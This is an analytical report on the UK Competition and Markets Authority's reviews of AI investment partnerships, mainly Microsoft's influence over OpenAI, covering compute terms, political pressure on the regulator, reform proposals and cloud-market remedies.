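These messages fit the CMA's account fairly well. Microsoft spoke to Altman, not to the board, and Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored him. Still, Microsoft was commenting on directors of a nonprofit in which it had no governance rights, partly to protect its own business. Neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board, though the messages do not show whether Nadella's objections were the reason.

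Microsoft's motives also seem to have been largely defensive. Courthouse News reported Nadella's evidence that he had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or going to Google or Musk. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reported that on 20 November 2023 he had signalled that Microsoft would play a larger part in OpenAI's governance. The observer right Microsoft gained the following month lasted about seven months.

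### Compute before and after January 2025

Supplying OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft more lasting influence. OpenAI had to buy a series of supercomputers that Microsoft would build for it, and it had to use Microsoft's Azure cloud for everything else, while its need for compute grew quickly. The CMA found that this arrangement gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI", which might make OpenAI less inclined to act independently. Microsoft's conduct, which the published text does not specify, had also limited how OpenAI could sell its models and work with companies that used other clouds.

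On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced new terms with OpenAI. OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure, but Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity. It took a right of first refusal instead, so OpenAI could go elsewhere for any capacity Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build more capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. These terms permitted the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States.

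Microsoft kept the exclusive right to supply compute for OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. The CMA accepted that the new terms reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, but concluded that Microsoft could still use compute "to exert a high degree of influence".

Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. In an internal email in April 2022, before the $10 billion investment, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. GeekWire reported that he testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and diverting scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. Nadella had an interest in playing down Microsoft's power when he testified, but he wrote the email long before the lawsuit. A supplier that relies on its customer's technology has less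 freedom to cut the customer off. The CMA does not weigh this point in its published reasoning, although doing so would have strengthened its conclusion.

### The licence and Apple

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI kept identical rights for itself and the licence excluded certain technology, including anything related to artificial general intelligence. Each company could sell products based on the licensed technology and shared revenue with the other. Both faced restrictions on commercial use, some of which involved consent.

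The CMA described three occasions on which OpenAI had considered working with someone else:

- In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a software developer that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead. The developer apparently built its own product through OpenAI's API instead.
- In the same period Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft "seems to have been content" for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple directly.
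- In the second half of 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue something that the CMA removed from the text.

Microsoft cited the Apple deal as proof of OpenAI's independence, but Microsoft did not mind that deal, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened if Microsoft had objected. ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI launched in August 2023, is a better example. Microsoft told the CMA that it directly targeted Microsoft's business customers. In May 2024, OpenAI also added features to ChatGPT that worked with Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive. The CMA accepted that OpenAI developed its models independently and followed some commercial strategies of its own.

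### How the two companies' accounts diverged

Microsoft conceded during the inquiry that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The concession did Microsoft little harm, because the CMA already held that view and was too late to act on it. It also meant that the CMA had to show de facto control, which is harder to prove. If Microsoft had first gained material influence in November 2023, the CMA might have been able to review the partnership as a merger under the easier test of material influence.

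OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had either material influence or de facto control over it. It said that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. But in September 2024 it told the CMA that Microsoft had a hold over five "critical inputs", and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The published decision does not identify the inputs.

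By then OpenAI had its own reasons to stress Microsoft's power. It was planning to restructure, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position in that process to gain more influence. The two companies were also discussing the compute terms they announced in January, since the CMA cites their October 2024 letters for the details. OpenAI's earlier denial had served its interests just as well, so neither account deserves much trust without other evidence.

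Early in the inquiry, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the CMA the same explanation of the consent provisions. The CMA looked for other evidence and then found "numerous instances" in their internal documents that appear, from the way the CMA introduces them, to contradict that explanation.

### How well the evidence supports the finding

The CMA rejected a finding of de facto control mainly because OpenAI had sometimes acted independently and against Microsoft's interests over compute, new investors and deals with other companies. Macfarlanes expects such examples to be important in future cases. But de facto control, like material influence, depends on what an investor can do, so an example shows a lack of control only if Microsoft wanted a different result and could not get it.

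Compute is an awkward example by that standard, because Microsoft had agreed to let OpenAI use other suppliers. The agreement may show OpenAI's strength, since a company that controlled OpenAI would have had little need to give up a valuable exclusive right. But it may equally show that Microsoft was short of capacity and happy for others to bear the cost. Microsoft also took part in the funding round that brought in the new investors. ChatGPT Enterprise is the clearest case of a conflict, though parent companies sometimes let their subsidiaries compete with them.

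The standard of proof makes the lack of a clear boundary between influence and control more important. In Phase 1, the CMA has jurisdiction if it believes that a relevant merger situation "is or may be" the case. To close the inquiry, it had to conclude that Microsoft did not even arguably have control. That is a confident conclusion about a company with a "high degree" of influence. The CMA may have had good grounds for it, but they may be in passages that it removed at the companies' request.

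Testimony at the Musk trial supplied the kind of detail missing from the decision. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Microsoft had obtained the right to take part in "major decisions" affecting how OpenAI commercialised its technology, and to place 20 full-time employees inside the company. These rights go well beyond an ordinary investor's, but the right to take part in decisions did not by itself let Microsoft make them. Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property, not control, according to Redmond Magazine (2026).

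The court did not settle the matter. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

### Relying on terms that changed during the inquiry

The CMA found that Microsoft did not "currently" have de facto control of OpenAI, "particularly in light of recent developments" that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute. The most important of these developments came about thirteen months into the inquiry and six weeks before the decision. If the CMA had decided in the autumn of 2024, Microsoft would still have been the exclusive supplier. The CMA did not say whether Microsoft had de facto control in 2023 or 2024.

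Macfarlanes suggest that Microsoft and OpenAI may have changed some terms in response to the inquiry. If so, they escaped review by loosening the partnership themselves. To avoid an in-depth merger investigation, companies normally have to offer the CMA binding commitments. Microsoft and OpenAI gave none, so they remained free to tighten the terms again.

The CMA replies that it has to judge the partnership in its current form. *UK Says OK to $13B Microsoft-OpenAI Deal* (Abdullahi, 2025) quotes its head of mergers, Joel Bamford, as saying that it had considered the evidence "in the round (including the recent changes)". This is reasonable up to a point, since an in-depth investigation of an arrangement that had already ended would have had little to fix, and the CMA could look again if Microsoft later increased its control. OpenAI's fast-growing demand for compute is also a simple commercial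 explanation for the new terms, and nothing in the published decision shows that the inquiry caused the change.

But the reply supports a finding only about March 2025. The decision does not determine whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI when it was OpenAI's exclusive supplier.

### The question of harm

Because the CMA found no change of control, it did not need to decide whether the partnership met the turnover or share of supply test or was still within the four-month limit. The share of supply test might have been easy to meet, since ChatGPT had accounted for nearly all of the combined share in the Inflection case. OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion, but the CMA withheld the UK figure.

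The CMA also left open whether the partnership harmed competition. Bamford said the finding was not "a clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. When the CMA opened the inquiry, it was mainly concerned that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which could hurt competing cloud providers and software companies. It also worried about the market for AI compute, where OpenAI might become an important customer, and about the overlap between the two companies' models and chatbots.

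Microsoft could cause some of this harm without controlling OpenAI, because an exclusive supply contract can keep a developer's models off rival clouds. The CMA had found that OpenAI's work with users of other clouds had already suffered. ChatGPT users in the United States have sued Microsoft over the same exclusivity, arguing that it undermined OpenAI. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration.

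## Were the reviews too lenient?

The CMA closed its OpenAI inquiry six weeks after the government replaced the CMA's chair with a former Amazon executive. Critics who think the CMA was too lenient with large technology companies often cite this timing first. But even if nobody pressured the CMA, the law may have given it too little power. Technology companies and their lawyers complain instead that the CMA should not have opened some of these inquiries.

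### The change of chair

On Christmas Eve 2024 the prime minister, the chancellor and the business secretary wrote to several regulators, including the CMA, telling them to remove barriers to economic growth. Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft’s OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus* recounts what followed. In January 2025 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, announced that the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, was stepping down. Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's UK business, became interim chair. In February Reynolds set out the government's priorities for the CMA in a new "strategic steer", which asked it to be "less risk averse". According to JD Supra's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda*, the chancellor ousted Bokkerink for failing to share "the strategic direction that this government are taking".

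Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove linked the decision to the arrival of a former Amazon boss at the CMA. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* quotes her as saying that the CMA had sat on the decision for over a year, but within weeks of that arrival "it has decided everything was absolutely fine all along, nothing to see here".

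The CMA had not decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was free of problems, as its head of mergers, Joel Bamford, said on the day it closed the inquiry. He gave only legal reasons for closing it. *Competition regulator will not investigate Microsoft partnership with OpenAI* (Landi, 2025) reproduces his statement.

Curling's point about timing is harder to dismiss, but she cited a sequence of events, not an instruction from ministers. Much of the CMA's reasoning also predates the political pressure. By February 2023, under a Conservative government, the CMA had concluded that Microsoft probably already had material influence, which ruled out the easier legal test. While Bokkerink was still chair, it found that the Mistral deal and both Anthropic deals did not qualify. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, launched a programme to make the CMA faster and more predictable for business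 in November 2024, two months before Bokkerink left.

The question left for March 2025 was whether a "high level" of influence amounted to control, a matter of degree that a nervous regulator might well judge differently. The CMA relied heavily on the looser compute terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 21 January 2025. The Guardian's report of Bokkerink's departure, which the blogger Lawson (2026) quotes in *CMA*, has the same date. The timing therefore cannot distinguish the commercial explanation from the political one, but internal papers showing what the case team thought in December 2024 could.

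The government clearly influences the CMA's general direction. Its steer is a public document, and the CMA cites it when choosing its work. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote in early 2026 that CMA interventions had fallen sharply over the previous year (*UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*). This decline supports the claim that the CMA became more cautious, but it is not evidence that anyone interfered in the OpenAI case.

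### What the thresholds miss

The criticism of the law is stronger. Turnover is a poor measure of a young AI developer, whose value lies mostly in models it has yet to build or sell. Because Anthropic fell below the thresholds, the CMA did not assess whether Amazon's investment harmed competition.

Under a test designed for such cases, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany, even when the target's sales are low. A similar test in the UK would have removed the obstacle of Anthropic's turnover, but the CMA would still have had to show that Amazon had material influence, a question it never decided. Lower thresholds would not have changed the Mistral and Google decisions, which depended only on influence.

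The OpenAI case showed a different gap in the rules, as Microsoft could increase its influence without a new review. Parliament could close this gap by letting the CMA review any large increase in influence. Under that rule, the CMA could have examined Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. But a start-up's main backer might also face a new merger inquiry at each funding round, when the start-up most needs the money.

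### How other authorities treated the same deals

No other authority found an easy solution to these problems. The Bundeskartellamt announced in November 2023 that Microsoft's involvement in OpenAI was not subject to German merger control. Its reasoning was close to the CMA's. It found that Microsoft had gained a relevant degree of influence in 2019, when OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany.

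The European Commission had to meet a higher threshold, because EU merger law requires "decisive influence", which is closer to the UK's de facto control than to material influence. According to National Technology News, the Commission concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, worried that partnerships might be "a disguise for one partner getting a controlling influence over the other".

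On Inflection, the European Commission and Germany's Bundeskartellamt agreed with the CMA that hiring a team and licensing its technology could amount to a merger, but only the CMA examined whether the deal did harm. The deal was too small for the EU's turnover thresholds, so the Commission depended on referrals from member states. Those states withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that countries without jurisdiction over a merger could not refer it. That November, the Bundeskartellamt decided that it could not review the deal because Inflection had too little business in Germany. A test based on deal value therefore does not solve the problem by itself, because the target must still have enough local activity.

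In the United States, the FTC examined the partnerships through a study, for which it can demand documents without first showing that a merger has taken place. In their January 2025 report, FTC staff described contract terms in more detail than the CMA's redacted decisions do, and warned that the partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of important inputs. But the report contained no ruling on whether any partnership was lawful, and it imposed no remedy. Compared with these results, the CMA's record does not look unusually lenient.

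### The case that the CMA went too far

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, told the CMA that Amazon had bought a minority stake without exclusivity and that Anthropic was free to find other partners. It also thought a 25% share of supply was implausible because the CMA had counted more than 300 foundation models. The number of models is weak evidence, since few of them competed with Claude, but the CMA found no measure on which the share of supply test was met.

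The submission also argues that merger control catches harmless deals along with harmful ones, whereas an investigation of a company's conduct starts from a suspected problem. It says companies may abandon a good deal because a review is slow and expensive, and nobody will then learn what the deal would have achieved. CCIA wanted the CMA to address market-wide concerns through its market investigations, and not to apply merger control to minority investments without objective signs of influence, such as board seats or vetoes.

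The history of Google's side letter counts against the proposal to wait for visible signs of influence. The CMA learned of Google's right to consult with Anthropic's management only because it was already looking into Amazon's deal. If it had waited, it might never have learned of this private arrangement.

The inquiries did not visibly deter the largest investors. In November 2024, eight weeks after the CMA's decision, Amazon announced that it would invest another $4 billion in Anthropic. This is limited reassurance, because smaller developers may struggle to afford the lawyers that Amazon and Anthropic can. Funding figures also don't show when an investor decides against backing a start-up.

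The complaint is most persuasive about Mistral. Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, called the grounds for suspecting material influence "threadbare at best". Under its guidance, the CMA was supposed to call in a case of possible material influence only if there was a reasonable chance of an in-depth investigation. Microsoft's tiny stake in Mistral made that unlikely. Yet before the CMA invited public comments, Microsoft had supplied a briefing paper, answered two inquiry letters and made a further submission on jurisdiction. Mistral, which had a few dozen employees, had answered a questionnaire and made its own submission.

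Hirst also objected that the dependency test was too vague. One critic he quoted asked, "What's the limiting principle?" Read broadly, the test might cover Netflix's use of Amazon's cloud or Apple's purchases of Qualcomm chips. Because the CMA could pursue only a few such relationships, Hirst expected it to treat similar companies differently. In the Mistral case, for example, the CMA opened its inquiry into Microsoft, although Nvidia bought more of the same bond issue and dominates the supply of AI chips.

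The CMA had a reason to take on a weak case, since it wanted to learn which arrangements the rules covered, and the result gave companies some guidance. But Mistral bore part of the burden of a test case that the CMA was very unlikely to take further.

### Closed lists for influence and share of supply

Lawyers most often complain that they cannot tell clients in advance whether the CMA will have jurisdiction. The law firm Willkie, in *Government proposes reset of the UK’s competition regime* (2026), says this is often true even of minority investments that the buyer does not expect to bring meaningful influence. The CMA revised its guidance in October 2025, adding the examples of supply contracts and vetoes discussed earlier. The government decided to go further than guidance, which can explain how the CMA uses its discretion but cannot remove it.

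The UK government's *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026), a consultation paper of 20 January, proposes that the CMA consider only five kinds of factor when it assesses material influence or de facto control:

- shareholdings or voting rights, either above a threshold such as 15% or at any level in combination with other factors
- the right to sit on the board or appoint directors
- special voting rights, or vetoes over strategic decisions
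- access to confidential strategic information
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

The last item would cover nearly everything in the AI partnerships, from compute contracts to convertible notes. Linklaters concludes in *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* that the CMA would keep significant discretion. In *Pushing ahead*, Norton Rose Fulbright also expects little practical difference.

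The closed list would not have brought any of the four deals that failed to qualify within the CMA's reach, because the CMA can already consider any factor it likes and the list could only take factors away. Microsoft's early influence over OpenAI would still count, because it came with money, a compute contract and the right to appoint a director, so the CMA would still have been too late to review how Microsoft acquired that influence.

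The Inflection decision is less secure because the same paper proposes a second closed list. At present the CMA may measure shares of supply by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers "or some other criterion, of whatever nature". The government would delete those last words for both the ordinary share of supply test and the hybrid test. In the Inflection case the CMA measured shares by visits to chatbot websites, which are not on the list.

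The CMA could argue that visits measure the quantity of chatbot services supplied, and it would probably succeed, since a free chatbot has no price or sales value. But Microsoft could have raised a new objection to the step on which jurisdiction depended. A reform meant to make the law more predictable could therefore cause the most trouble for free digital services, where the ordinary measures work worst. The government would keep the power to add criteria later.

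In its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* response, the CMA supported both lists and asked for no additions. But it questioned whether a proposal to give the business secretary a formal role in more of its guidance was consistent with its status as an independent authority.

Other respondents worried more about who would decide the most serious cases. An independent panel currently makes Phase 2 merger decisions, and the CMA's chair and chief executive have no part in them. The government would replace the panel's groups with committees of the CMA's board. At least half of each committee would be non-executive directors or outside experts, and a finding against a merger would need a two-thirds majority. The government says the change would make the CMA's leaders answerable for its biggest decisions. MLex reported that businesses, people speaking for consumers and people involved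 in enforcement all feared the CMA would be seen as less independent.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included a Competition Reform Bill to carry out the changes. Lord Sharpe of Epsom warned in the Lords the next day that removing the panel risked "increasing the potential for political influence over competition cases", according to Parallel Parliament's *King’s Speech Debate* (2026). The change would not have affected the five AI inquiries, because none reached Phase 2. But it could let a chair installed by ministers influence later ones, so the worry Curling raised about OpenAI is stronger as an objection to the bill. The government was still analysing the responses at the end of October 2026, according to its page on *Refining our competition regime*, and it does not appear to have introduced the bill since.

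### What happened to the partnerships

Microsoft's position at OpenAI changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft held about 27% of it afterwards. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal over new compute that it had kept in January.

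This partly supports the CMA's judgement that OpenAI was becoming less reliant on Microsoft. It also shows how little the law lets the CMA do about a partner whose initial gain of influence it missed. A holding that could allow the CMA to review a new investor's deal would matter, in Microsoft's case, only as evidence of control.

Amazon's second $4 billion investment in Anthropic raises a similar issue. Anthropic named Amazon its primary partner for training models as well as its main cloud provider. This strengthened the case that Anthropic depended on Amazon, just after the CMA had left undecided whether Amazon had influence over it. But to review the new agreement, the CMA would again have had to find a threshold that Anthropic met.

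### The CMA's other powers over cloud services

CCIA had argued that the CMA should use its market powers instead of merger control, and the CMA had a market case under way. Its *Cloud services market investigation*, which ended on 31 July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, each with up to 40% of UK customers' cloud spending. Customers found it hard to switch, partly because providers charge egress fees for moving data out of their clouds. Microsoft also charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charged customers of its own Azure cloud.

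The investigation recommended that the CMA give priority to considering Amazon and Microsoft for "strategic market status", a designation under the 2024 Act that lets the CMA impose rules on a powerful digital firm even when there is no merger. The CMA's board chose a softer course in its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, and did not open a strategic market status investigation into either company's cloud business. Instead, the two companies promised to drop egress fees for UK customers switching provider, lower them for customers using several clouds, and connect their data centres directly. The CMA did open a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software, after seeing no material progress on licensing.

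Cardell said the CMA had "seen real progress" on cloud and expected more. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls the decision a surprise and asks whether the CMA is using its new powers too little. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* stresses that the commitments are not binding.

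Gurr recused himself from this decision, and another director chaired the discussion. That answers the narrowest version of Foxglove's complaint, that a former Amazon executive was deciding how to treat Amazon. But the CMA still did not open the investigation its own inquiry had recommended, so the gentler approach evidently does not depend on him alone. The board listed the government's steer among the factors it considered, along with the resources required and the likely benefit to the UK.

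The CMA has kept up some pressure since. On 16 October 2026 it said that Amazon and Microsoft could do more to help customers switch (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). The same day it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software (*Proposed decision*, 2026); a final decision is due by 13 February 2027. Ingham reports that the CMA is also looking at bundling and at rivals to Copilot (*Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, 2026). In November it sent cloud developers a questionnaire about switching (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

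These powers could address some of the CMA's fears about the OpenAI partnership, especially if Microsoft used its office software to favour Copilot over other assistants. They have done less about the supply of compute to AI developers. Lower egress fees help businesses move their data, but they do not give a developer new chips or release it from an exclusive contract. In September 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, called for a new steer that would put "reducing barriers to entry for competitors" ahead of attracting investment from incumbents. According to Lawson, the government replied that it backed the CMA to use its tools "as robustly as it considers necessary".
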